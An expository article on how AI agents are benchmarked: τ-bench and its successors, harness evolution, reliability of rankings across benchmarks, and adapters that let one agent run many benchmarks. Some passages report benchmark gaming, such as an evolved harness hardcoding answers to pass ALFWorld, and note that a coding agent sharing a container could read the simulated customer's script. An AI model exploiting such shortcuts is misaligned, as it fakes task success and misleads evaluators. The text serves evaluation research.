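An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a $\text{pass}^4$ of $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The similarly named pass@k is much more lenient because it counts a task as solved if *any* of the $k$ attempts succeeds. The same agent's pass@4 is 99.8%.

An average score of 80% doesn't always mean a $\text{pass}^4$ of 41%, though. An agent that always completes four-fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest also averages 80%, but its $\text{pass}^4$ is 80% too. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemini-3-Flash completed 82% of airline tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally difficult, its $\text{pass}^3$ would have been about 55%, but it was 68%. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated on particular tasks. This is better for a company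 than unpredictable failure, because the company can send those kinds of request to a person.

### Faulty customers and untested rules

The simulated customer is itself a language model and sometimes departs from its script. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of about 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. They found errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the customer's error made the task impossible to complete, even for a perfect agent. The researchers think the telecom customer was more reliable because it could read the state of its phone instead of relying on written instructions, although the 6% is only three conversations.

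Stronger models probably make fewer of these errors, but scores still depend heavily on which model plays the customer. Keren and colleagues ran the same agents with two different models as the customer. GPT-5.2 completed 92% of the retail tasks when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer, but 69% when another copy of GPT-5.2 did. That drop took it from ahead of Gemini-3-Flash as an agent to 18 points behind. Two τ-bench scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same model played the customer in both.

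Some of the original tasks were also wrong, and other researchers corrected them in a version called τ-Bench Verified. Keren and colleagues counted 8 of the 50 airline tasks that had needed a different expected action or a substantially rewritten script.

Even a correct set of tasks may leave much of a policy untested. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) divided the airline policy into separate rules and asked two language models which rules the customer's requests conflicted with in each task. They counted a rule as covered if requests in at least three tasks conflicted with it. On the corrected airline tasks in τ³-bench, the latest version, coverage was 31% by one model's judgments and 46% by the other's. The 50 tasks averaged only 0.38 to 0.60 conflicts each.

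Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the rules are not challenged by any task. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they also count a rule as uncovered when one or two tasks challenge it. The measure also leaves out most rules about the agent's own conduct, such as getting confirmation before changing a booking, which come up in almost every conversation. But if only one or two tasks test a refund rule, an airline can't learn much from the score about whether an agent will follow it.

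### Near-saturation and the TASTE tasks

By 2026 the best scores on τ²-bench were close to the maximum. Gemini-3-Flash completed 94% of the telecom tasks with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. A year earlier, GPT-4.1 had completed 34% of them with a different model playing the customer.

Keren and colleagues developed TASTE, a method for generating harder and more varied tasks. It starts with a sequence of tool calls and builds a situation around it, whereas benchmark designers usually invent the situation first and then work out which calls would resolve it. A simple statistical model proposes sequences, and a language model judges whether each could arise in a realistic case. The program groups similar sequences and picks one from each group. A language model writes a customer script and database records to fit each chosen sequence. An agent then has to complete the task with partial hints,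 which confirms that it can be solved. Finally, another model makes the task harder, for instance by adding a flight on the right route that has no seats left, or by having the customer insist on something the policy forbids.

The table shows the percentage of corrected τ²-bench tasks and of TASTE tasks that each of three models completed, with Gemini-3-Flash simulating the customer.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
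|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |

Keren and colleagues take the drops as a sign that high scores on the older tasks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. Falling scores alone are weak evidence for that, because the researchers set out to make the tasks harder and chose the model that lowered success rates most. Differences between models are more informative. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 72% on the original airline tasks, but Claude scored almost twice as high on the new ones. The original tasks did not reveal a large difference in how well the two models cope with misleading records and difficult customers.

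The team also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, where the scores of four agents fell by between 29% and 40% in relative terms. These preliminary results suggest that AppWorld's original tasks also leave out many of the harder combinations of functions.

### τ³-bench and after

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects many of the older tasks and adds a banking domain. The bank's policies and product details are spread over 698 documents, and Sierra says a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to discover them as it reads. To handle a disputed card payment, the agent may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

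When the benchmark came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, it still completed only 40%. The main difficulty in BrowseComp-Plus was finding the right documents, but the banking agent also has to apply what it finds to a particular customer's case and carry out the steps correctly.

Sierra also tested agents that talk with customers by phone. They completed 31% to 51% of tasks on a clear line and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. Text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address at the start of a call and then could not confirm who the customer was.

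By October 2026, Artificial Analysis already listed both the τ²-bench telecom tasks and the τ³-bench banking tasks as legacy evaluations, outside its main index. That index now includes AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 tasks in business software. An agent that breaks one of the benchmark's guardrails gets no credit for the task, even if it finishes the work.

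## Why test one agent on all of these?

The four kinds of task differ in nearly everything an agent has to deal with. This table compares them, with benchmarks from the Open Agent Leaderboard as examples.

| | Code change (SWE-bench) | Research (BrowseComp-Plus) | Many possible actions (AppWorld) | Conversation under rules (TauBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | An issue and the project's code | A question made of clues, and a collection of documents | A user's request, their login details and documentation for the apps | The company's policy and records, and whatever the customer reveals |
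| Action space | Commands and edits to files | Searches | Python code that calls 457 functions | Messages and about a dozen tools |
| Other parties | None | None | Nobody to talk to, but payments reach other people's accounts | A simulated customer, who sometimes has tools too |
| Written rules | None | None | None | A policy |
| Stopping point | When the agent decides its patch is ready | When an answer seems to fit every clue | When the agent considers the request complete | When the conversation ends |
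| Grading | Hidden tests | A model compares a short answer with the reference answer | Checks on the final database, including for unwanted changes | Mainly a comparison of the final records with a target |

Some of the SWE-bench entries depend on the evaluator. As the ICLR post points out, SWE-bench has no standard instructions on how an agent should solve an issue or submit its patch, so evaluators write their own. τ-bench leaves less to the evaluator, because its standard instructions let an agent either send a message or use a tool in each turn, but not both.

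There are three main arguments for running one agent on all four kinds of task. Each kind doesn't test some abilities that the others require, an agent tailored to one benchmark will probably do badly on the rest, and an advantage specific to one benchmark counts for less in an average over several.

### Demands that each kind leaves out

A habit that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt it with another. An agent that repairs software has to guess what a vague issue means, while one that changes flight bookings has to ask before it acts. Changing nothing always fails in software repair, but it is correct when an airline customer asks for a cancellation they have no right to.

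If a developer instructed an agent to ask for confirmation before changing anything, its airline scores would probably rise, but on SWE-bench it might stop and wait for an answer that never comes. Evaluators would miss this conflict if they tested a different agent on each benchmark, because good results from two agents don't show that one agent can do both jobs.

The developers of the Open Agent Leaderboard give a similar reason for choosing their six benchmarks. They did not think any one of them captured general agency, but they thought the six together tested very different things.

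*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) left open whether the field needs benchmarks that span several domains or would do better to combine results from single-domain benchmarks. The Open Agent Leaderboard combines existing benchmarks. This is simpler, but the agent receives only the actions for the current task, so it never has to work out which kind of task it is facing.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how much difference it makes when a model has to pick the right tools from a larger set. They ran ten models on 496 tasks from seven benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp and τ²-bench, under two conditions. In one, the model had only the tools for the task's own benchmark. In the other, it had the tools for all seven and had to pick out the ones it needed.

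Most models' average scores fell by 10% to 30% in relative terms when they had the tools from all the benchmarks. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1 overall, and from 60 to 32 on τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by only 7%, and its BrowseComp score rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues found that some models had used tools from other benchmarks to improve their searches. In one case, an agent that needed details of an AI model found a tool for searching Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, and retrieved information that ordinary web searches had missed.

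These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The drop may have come from the combined instructions, the larger choice of tools, or both. Still, an average over separately run benchmarks probably overstates how well an agent would do if it had to handle all these jobs in a single setup.

### Exposing tailored agents

A SWE-bench score alone can't show whether developers fitted an agent closely to SWE-bench. Research on *harness evolution* shows how extensive this fitting can be. In this method, an agent attempts a set of tasks, then a model reads the results and edits the agent's harness. After repeated cycles, the developers keep the highest-scoring version.

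Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. In 21 of them the score on the development tasks rose significantly, and the researchers divided each of these gains into three parts:

$$S(\text{new harness}) - S(\text{old harness}) = O + T + G.$$

$O$ is overfitting. To measure it, they disabled every shortcut they could find that worked only because of how the benchmark was built, and recorded how far the score fell. $T$ is the gain the old harness would get from using as much computation as the new one, for example by attempting a task ten times and taking the most common answer. $G$ is the remainder, and any general improvement can be at most this large.

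On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The most extreme example came from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find and move objects. The harness for one very small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It contained a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and fixed procedures, such as taking things to the fridge to cool them, and it completed every development task without calling the model.

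A mixed set would expose this harness, since a program built around household objects can't repair Django or rebook a flight. New tasks from ALFWorld might not expose it, because they would probably involve the same objects in the same places. Ding and colleagues point out that held-out tasks in general often share the quirks of the tasks that the developers used.

Many evolved harnesses fail even that easier test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that harnesses evolved on one group of Terminal-Bench tasks scored within 1.4 percentage points of the original harness on another group. Ding and colleagues found overfitting in only one of the five SWE-bench cases with significant gains, apparently a much better result than on ALFWorld. But in two of the other four, the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks, so those gains did not come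 from a general improvement, even though the method assigned all of them to $G$.

Work on one benchmark can also improve an agent's performance on others. *MemoHarness* (2026), which presents a method for adapting a harness from experience, reports that changes learned on a single benchmark improved scores on some unrelated ones. For instance, changes learned on programming problems helped with a multilingual knowledge test. The gains were selective, so an evaluator needs several benchmarks to find out where they appear.

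The average over those benchmarks can also mislead, because a large gain on one benchmark can look like improvement on all of them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own 49-line harness using tasks from five benchmarks. On five other benchmarks not used in that process, the new harness scored about 12.5 points higher on average than the original. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, and scores on the other four changed little. This may be because the new harness could shorten a long history of searches, which the original had no way to do.

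An agent may score low outside its home benchmark because it was tailored to that benchmark, but it may also lack the ability, or the evaluator may have connected it badly. A developer could also tailor an agent to the entire mixed set. For example, a harness could recognise each of the six benchmarks from its instructions and load different prompts for each, which would in effect make it six specialised agents. The Open Agent Leaderboard's rules forbid this kind of benchmark-specific tuning, but readers could not detect it from the scores alone.

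### How peculiar advantages cancel

Even an agent that nobody has tailored to a benchmark will suit some benchmarks better than others. For example, its model may have been trained on far more Python than customer service. Ranking agents on several benchmarks instead of one reduces the effect of these differences, because an agent's advantage on one benchmark will partly offset its disadvantage on another.

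*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) works this out with *generalizability theory*, a statistical method that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measuring human behaviour. The method separates the differences among scores by source, then calculates how much each source would change a ranking.

Hardy and colleagues start with $p$, the chance that a given model in a given harness completes a given task. They treat its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as a sum of effects. These include the difficulty of the benchmark and of the task within it, and the general strength of the model and of the harness. They also include *interactions*, which are advantages that depend on a combination. For example, a model may do better on one benchmark than its general level would predict, or work unusually well in one harness. The variance of each effect,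 $\sigma^2$, measures how much that effect differs from case to case.

Many of these effects can't change how the models rank. If every model attempts the same tasks in the same harness, a hard benchmark lowers all their scores without reordering them. Only chance and interactions that involve the model can change the ranking.

*Ranking reliability* is the share of the variation among models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Suppose evaluators use $n_B$ benchmarks with $n_T$ tasks each, and run every model in $n_H$ harnesses. The reliability is then

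$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MBH}^2}{n_B n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_B n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_B n_T n_H}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' general levels, which the evaluator wants to measure. The other terms are noise. $\sigma_{MB}^2$ is the variance from advantages on particular benchmarks, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ from advantages in particular harnesses, and $\sigma_{MBH}^2$ from advantages that need both a particular benchmark and a particular harness. $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is the variance from advantages on particular tasks, and $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything left over, including luck. Each noise variance is divided by the number of separate cases the evaluator averages over.

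Adding tasks therefore shrinks only the last two terms. If all the tasks come from one benchmark, the ranking still includes all of $\sigma_{MB}^2$, however many tasks there are.

Now fix the number of harnesses and the total number of tasks, $N = n_B n_T$. The noise becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \frac{\sigma_{MB}^2 + \sigma_{MBH}^2/n_H}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_{MT}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_H}{N}.$$

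Only the middle term depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks among benchmarks, and it shrinks as $n_B$ grows. Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks therefore raises the reliability, unless models have no benchmark-specific advantages.

An example with invented numbers, ignoring harnesses, shows how large the effect can be. The variance between models is 1, the model-by-benchmark variance is also 1, and the two task-level variances add up to 5.

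| Benchmarks | Tasks in total | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.05) | 0.49 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) | 0.77 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) | 0.67 |

With one benchmark, the reliability never passes 0.50 however many tasks the evaluator adds. Twenty tasks spread over four benchmarks do better than that.

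Under the usual assumptions, the reliability $R$ is the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores evaluators would get by averaging over every benchmark, task and harness of the relevant kind. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a test with a reliability of 0.49 puts about 75% of pairs of models in the right order, and one with a reliability of 0.77 about 84%. Guessing would get 50%, so the test is useful, but even at 0.77 it gets about 16% of pairs wrong.

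### What the data show

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 rollouts (single attempts by an agent at a task) from 22 benchmarks. Almost all the rollouts came from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover web navigation, scientific programming, software repair, customer service and a few other areas. The other 13 benchmarks came from Harbor-Index, a small collection of difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues assembled, and contributed only a handful of tasks each. The data include 13 harnesses and 54 models, with one model at two levels of reasoning effort counted as two models.

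The main projection uses only the nine larger benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. By the same conversion as before, the share of pairs ranked correctly would rise from about 73% to 83%. Their separate analysis of the Harbor-Index data found a change in the same direction.

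Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The estimates are roughly 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model-by-benchmark advantages, 0.13 for model-by-harness advantages and 0.30 for advantages that depend on all three. With these values, one harness and unlimited tasks, the formula gives 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine, close to the published projections. Unlimited benchmarks would raise the result only to 0.82, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of harness. Evaluators can reduce that noise only by running the models in more harnesses.

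#### Ranking agents and ranking models

The reliability of a ranking depends heavily on whether it is meant to compare whole agents, each with its own harness, or only the models. A model that works unusually well in its harness should rank higher in a comparison of agents, but that advantage is noise in a comparison of models. The table shows the study's estimates for five of the nine benchmarks.

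| Benchmark | Ranking whole agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online Mind2Web (using real websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across the nine benchmarks, the estimates run from 0.935 to 0.994 for whole agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding more tasks would barely help rank models, since the largest possible gain is 0.097, on the τ-bench airline tasks.

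The high figures for whole agents show that the ranking would probably hold on a new batch of tasks *from the same benchmark*, but they don't show that the best agent at airline requests would also be among the best at software repair.

The study's pooled estimates also allow a rough calculation for whole agents, counting differences between harnesses as part of what the ranking should capture. One benchmark with unlimited tasks would rank agents across different kinds of task with a reliability of about 0.56, and six benchmarks would reach about 0.89. These two numbers are much less certain than the others because 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether such a harness is good in general or just good for its benchmark. But they suggest that a mixed set is at least as useful for comparing agents as for comparing models.

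The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran one harness, HAL Generalist, on eight of its nine benchmarks. It therefore came closer to testing one agent on all of them than the ICLR post's description of fixed setups suggests.

#### Changing the harness

Hardy and colleagues also calculate *inter-harness reliability*, which measures how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, where changing the harness could easily change which model ranks first, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

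A new harness can also change which tasks an agent completes without changing its overall score much. The researchers estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks they suit. A developer who compares two harnesses only by their average scores would miss these differences.

All these results concern rankings. Scores are less dependable, because a harder set of tasks or a worse harness can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. For several benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of the scores stayed near zero even with more tasks. So a claim like "this model completes 60% of customer-service tasks" needs much stronger evidence than "this model is better than that one".

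#### Buying breadth with fewer tasks

Breadth doesn't have to cost more, because evaluators can use fewer tasks from each benchmark. Running all the agents on the nine full benchmarks cost over $47,000. According to the projections, about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of around 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%.

The researchers repeatedly drew small random samples of tasks and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average correlation was 0.93, but models still moved by about four places on average, and a different model came top in roughly one sample out of six. A sample this small is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to reliably identify the best one.

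Choosing tasks carefully may work better than choosing them at random. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only tasks with a 30% to 70% success rate in earlier attempts, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are little help in ranking agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved each benchmark's ranking.

The share of tasks that evaluators can safely drop varies widely between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks it takes to tell which of two agents scores higher on the full benchmark. AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks to meet Huang's targets for errors and undecided cases, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The analysis counts even a one-task difference, so a benchmark with many nearly tied agents needs almost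 all its tasks. The exact order of nearly tied agents on SWE-bench matters much less in a ranking across several kinds of work, so an evaluator could probably cut more tasks for that purpose.

#### A check against outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues then tested whether their estimates of the models' general levels matched results on four outside benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified, τ²-bench and BFCL v4 (which tests how well models call functions). For SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, they first removed the related benchmark from their own data and re-estimated the levels.

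The estimates had an average Kendall's rank correlation of 0.789 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of each model's scores. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The estimates did better than the simple average on all four benchmarks.

The evidence behind those averages is limited. Only six models had results on τ²-bench, which makes 15 pairs. The adjusted estimates put 14 of those pairs in the same order as τ²-bench did, while the simple average did so for 10. Two of the other comparisons involved seven models each, and only SWE-bench Verified had as many as 20. The adjusted estimates' advantage was not large enough to rule out chance on any of the four benchmarks.

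The check tests the statistical adjustment. Different models had run on different benchmarks and in different harnesses, so some had higher simple averages because their conditions were easier. The check doesn't directly test breadth, because both methods used the same collection of benchmarks. A direct test would compare predictions from one benchmark with predictions from several, using the same number of tasks.

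### What the argument assumes

Above all, the formula assumes that the benchmarks are a random sample of the tasks one cares about, but evaluators pick benchmarks that are public, well known and possible to grade automatically. If the work one cares about includes writing reports or negotiating contracts, the projected rise to 0.75 doesn't show which agents would do it well, because those tasks are unlike any in the set.

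The formula also assumes that a model's advantage on one benchmark is unrelated to its advantage on another. Three of the Open Agent Leaderboard's six benchmarks are from the TauBench family, and an agent that handles policies well probably has an edge on all three. In the invented example, six unrelated benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.82. If a model's advantage were identical on three of them, the six would be only as informative as three unrelated benchmarks, and the reliability would be 0.72. The actual reliability depends on how closely the benchmarks correlate.

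Using many benchmarks protects a ranking against the peculiarities of any one of them, but not against peculiarities they all share. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble all the popular agent benchmarks, the resulting gain does not cancel out, and the formula counts it as general ability.

Benchmarks are also not interchangeable. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of the nine in turn, removing CORE-Bench Hard did the most damage, because it separated strong models from weak ones better than any other. Adding a benchmark on which nearly every model gets the same score would help little. The corollary also leaves out the work of setting up each new benchmark, which can be considerable when the benchmark was designed for a different kind of agent.

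The estimates also depend on which models are compared. If the models are nearly equal, $\sigma_M^2$ is small and the reliability is low, no matter how good the benchmarks are. The projections would therefore change for a group of models closer together or further apart than these 54.

The argument doesn't apply to someone who needs an agent for just one kind of work. If a company only wants software repaired, the test should measure a model's special advantage at software repair. In the invented example, the model-by-benchmark variance then counts as signal rather than noise, so 100 tasks from a single software benchmark give a reliability of $2/2.05$, or 0.98.

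## How can one agent run on benchmarks built for different agents?

Most agent benchmarks come with code that starts an agent, gives it a task and collects its actions. This code usually works with only one kind of agent. The ICLR post gives three examples. In a customer-service benchmark like τ-bench, the agent is a function called `generate_next_message`, which takes a customer's message or a tool's output and returns a message. In a web-browsing benchmark, the agent is a function called `next_action`, which returns a browser action such as a click or scroll. In a terminal benchmark, the agent receives an environment and sends commands to it through a function called `exec`.

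The benchmarks require different actions, such as clicking on a link or talking to a customer, and an agent built only for browsing or only for chat can't do both. They also differ in whether the benchmark or the agent controls the loop. The browsing and chat benchmarks call the agent once per step, while the terminal benchmark starts the agent and lets it work until it stops. Finished products such as Claude Code run their own loop, so an evaluator can't connect one directly to code that requests a single message at a time.

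The written instructions are also an obstacle. SWE-bench has no standard instructions, while τ-bench's mix the task with assumptions about the agent. The same few lines require the agent to follow the policy and to produce only valid JSON, a structured data format. An agent that acts by writing Python can follow the policy but can't produce only JSON. The results also need converting, because SWE-bench records a success as "resolved", AppWorld as "success" and τ-bench as a reward of 1.

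### Five levels of agent evaluation

The ICLR post sorts evaluations by how freely an evaluator can combine agents and environments. A *protocol* here is a fixed set of conventions for exchanging actions and observations.

| Level | What an evaluator can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one skill, such as tool calling, with a text prompt and a text answer | BFCL, GSM8K (school mathematics) |
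| 2 | Test an agent in one interactive environment with its own setup | τ-bench, AppWorld, SWE-bench |
| 3 | Swap models across several benchmarks, each with a fixed agent | Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) |
| 4 | Run one agent on many benchmarks, if it uses the required protocol | BrowserGym (web browsers), Harbor (terminals) |
| 5 | Run any agent in any environment, in its native form | None when the post came out |

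The levels rank benchmarks by flexibility, not task quality, so a level-2 benchmark may test its own domain better than any benchmark at a higher level.

Some of the placements are also debatable. HAL seems to belong above level 3, because it accepts any agent that provides one Python function, and even in the original paper one general-purpose harness ran on three of the nine benchmarks. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI inside Harbor as complete agents, although the post says Harbor's command-line protocol keeps agents like Claude Code from being tested as intended. The difference between levels 4 and 5 is a matter of degree.

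### Three ways to connect agents and benchmarks

To run an agent on HAL's evaluation harness (as distinct from the harness around a model), a developer only has to supply a function called `run`, which takes a task as input and returns a set of responses, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. HAL starts the agent, records its costs and passes the responses to the benchmark's scoring code. This cut the time needed to set up a benchmark from as much as a week of someone's work to hours. But the function's inputs and outputs don't specify which actions a task allows or how to perform them, so part of the translation between benchmark and agent still has to happen inside the agent.

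Harbor standardises the task instead. Each task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. For SWE-bench, these are the text of the issue, a container (an isolated system with the project's code installed), the hidden tests and the human programmers' patch. For a multiple-choice science question, the instruction is to write the letter of the chosen answer to a certain file, and the test compares that letter with the correct one. The solution is used to check the task itself. If the solution fails the tests, there is a fault in the tests, the environment or the solution.

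*AgentCompass* (2026), a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly separates the benchmark, harness and environment. It can also start products such as Claude Code inside the environment.

The Open Agent Leaderboard describes every benchmark by its *task* (what to do), *context* (what to know) and *actions* (what the agent may do). For an airline conversation, the task would be to help the customer, the context would include the policy, and the actions would be the airline's tools plus sending a message. The leaderboard's software, Exgentic, offers those actions in a form the agent already uses. This may be Python functions, ordinary tool calls or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an outside service to publish a list of tools with descriptions and required inputs. Agents also keep their own tools. This setup comes closest to level 5 because it specifies what an agent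 may do but leaves the method to the agent.

### Why adapters save work

Without a common form, someone has to connect every agent to every benchmark. With $m$ benchmarks and $n$ agents, that makes $mn$ connections. With a common form, each benchmark needs one adapter and each agent needs one connection, which makes $m + n$. The saving is

$$mn - (m+n) = (m-1)(n-1) - 1.$$

A shared interface saves more work as the number of agents and benchmarks grows, because each agent and benchmark is connected once, rather than every agent to every benchmark. With two agents and two benchmarks, both approaches take four connections. The Open Agent Leaderboard has five agents and six benchmarks, so it needs 11 connections instead of 30. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, which means about 102 connections instead of about 1,760.

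These counts overstate the saving somewhat. An adapter has to work with agents its author has never seen, so it takes more care to write than a connection to one familiar agent. Human reviewers and review bots left over 10,000 comments on Harbor's adapters. The saving also applies only to writing the code, not to checking it. Some faults appear only when a particular agent runs on a particular benchmark, so a complete check would still have to cover all 1,760 pairs.

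### A customer conversation for a coding agent

Conversations are probably the hardest of the four kinds of task to translate for a coding agent. Shi and colleagues had an adapter for τ³-bench but left it out of their large evaluation because they lacked the time and computing power. The AgentCompass team ran τ³-bench only with the benchmark's official workflow.

In one τ²-bench telecom task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The original benchmark sends each of the agent's messages to the customer and returns the customer's reply. A coding agent normally takes one instruction, works with its shell and files, and prints a final message when it finishes. If it prints "Please check whether airplane mode is on", nobody answers and the run ends. The phone still has no signal, so the agent fails even though its first question was right.

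The table shows one way to adapt the task.

| Part of the task | Original τ²-bench | Version for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | The agent's messages go straight to the customer | A new tool, `message_customer`, sends a message and returns the reply |
| Company records | 13 tools in the benchmark's own format | The same 13 tools, as MCP tools or commands |
| Customer's phone | 30 tools that only the customer can use | The same tools, in a separate container that the agent's shell can't reach |
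| Instructions | The policy, and a rule that each turn is either a message or a tool call | The policy, and a note that the customer sees only what the agent sends with `message_customer` |
| Start | The customer describes the problem in the chat | The task description includes the customer's first message |
| End | The conversation ends | The agent stops, or `message_customer` reports that the customer has left |
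| Grading | A check of the final state | The same check |

The simulated customer needs no rewriting because it is already a separate part of τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced it with people and kept the same agent and grader.

The separate container matters because a coding agent, unlike a chat agent, can do more than call the tools it receives. If the simulator's files were in the coding agent's container, the agent could read the customer's script or switch off airplane mode itself.

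Even a careful translation changes the test a little. The coding agent can now write out its reasoning without the customer seeing it, and it can write a script that looks up several records at once. But an agent that forgets to use `message_customer` and prints its question as usual will fail for a reason unrelated to customer service.

### What translation can change

An adapter's author has to describe each action, and the wording can reveal part of the answer. If the description of `message_customer` suggested asking about airplane mode, the agent would have less to work out. The ICLR post therefore recommends that environments describe actions and observations without hinting at a strategy.

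Translating a benchmark can also remove help that the original provided. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, automatically adds common Python imports to each submitted program. Harbor's adapter adds them too, because some otherwise correct programs would crash without them.

Giving an agent new tools can change what a task tests. Reasoning Gym generates logic and mathematics puzzles for a model to answer directly. In Harbor's version, agents write code to compute the answers, and they score substantially higher.

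A benchmark's instructions sometimes contradict the agent's own. In AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark in HAL, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. But the instructions in the harness that HAL used were to return an answer anyway and mark the attempt as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models roughly followed both sets of instructions by explaining in the answer field why they were abstaining, which the grader marked wrong.

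Adapters can also be broken. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps where events, such as a new message, happen while the agent works. People who reviewed four GAIA2 tasks in Harbor found that the adapter never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

This kind of fault can be hard to notice. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, ran the same small software task in seven harnesses. They had entered a password variable in the wrong format in one configuration file, so the code-hosting service refused every call the agent made through MCP. The agent still completed part of the task, at a normal cost, and the record showed no error. The only clue was that the agent named the faulty variable in its closing message. Failed runs seemed to account for over 40% of spending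 on MCP before the researchers corrected the mistake, and 12.9% afterwards.

Translating a benchmark can also remove a flaw in it. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one fixed harness, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on AgentBench's database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. AgentBench extracted actions from free text and often failed to read them, so its original score partly measured formatting. UniACE uses structured tool calls instead.

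Other scores in the same study fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 35.5 percentage points on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 23.8 on its airline tasks. UniACE changed the prompts, the tool format and the control loop together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. The stated limit of 20 steps per agent may have cut some runs short, but the recorded averages for these two sets of tasks are 22 and 24 steps, so it is unclear how the limit worked.

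### What parity experiments can detect

Shi and colleagues run two main checks on each Harbor adapter. The first is to run the benchmark's own solutions, which should all pass. This exposes faults in the environment or the grader. For DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, they had to make eleven corrections to the scoring script before the benchmark's own solutions passed.

They then run a *parity experiment*, which compares the adapted benchmark with the original. The same agent attempts the same tasks in both versions, usually three times per version, with the same model, tools, prompt and settings. If the scores from $k$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{k}$. The adapter passes if these standard errors can explain the gap between the two means.

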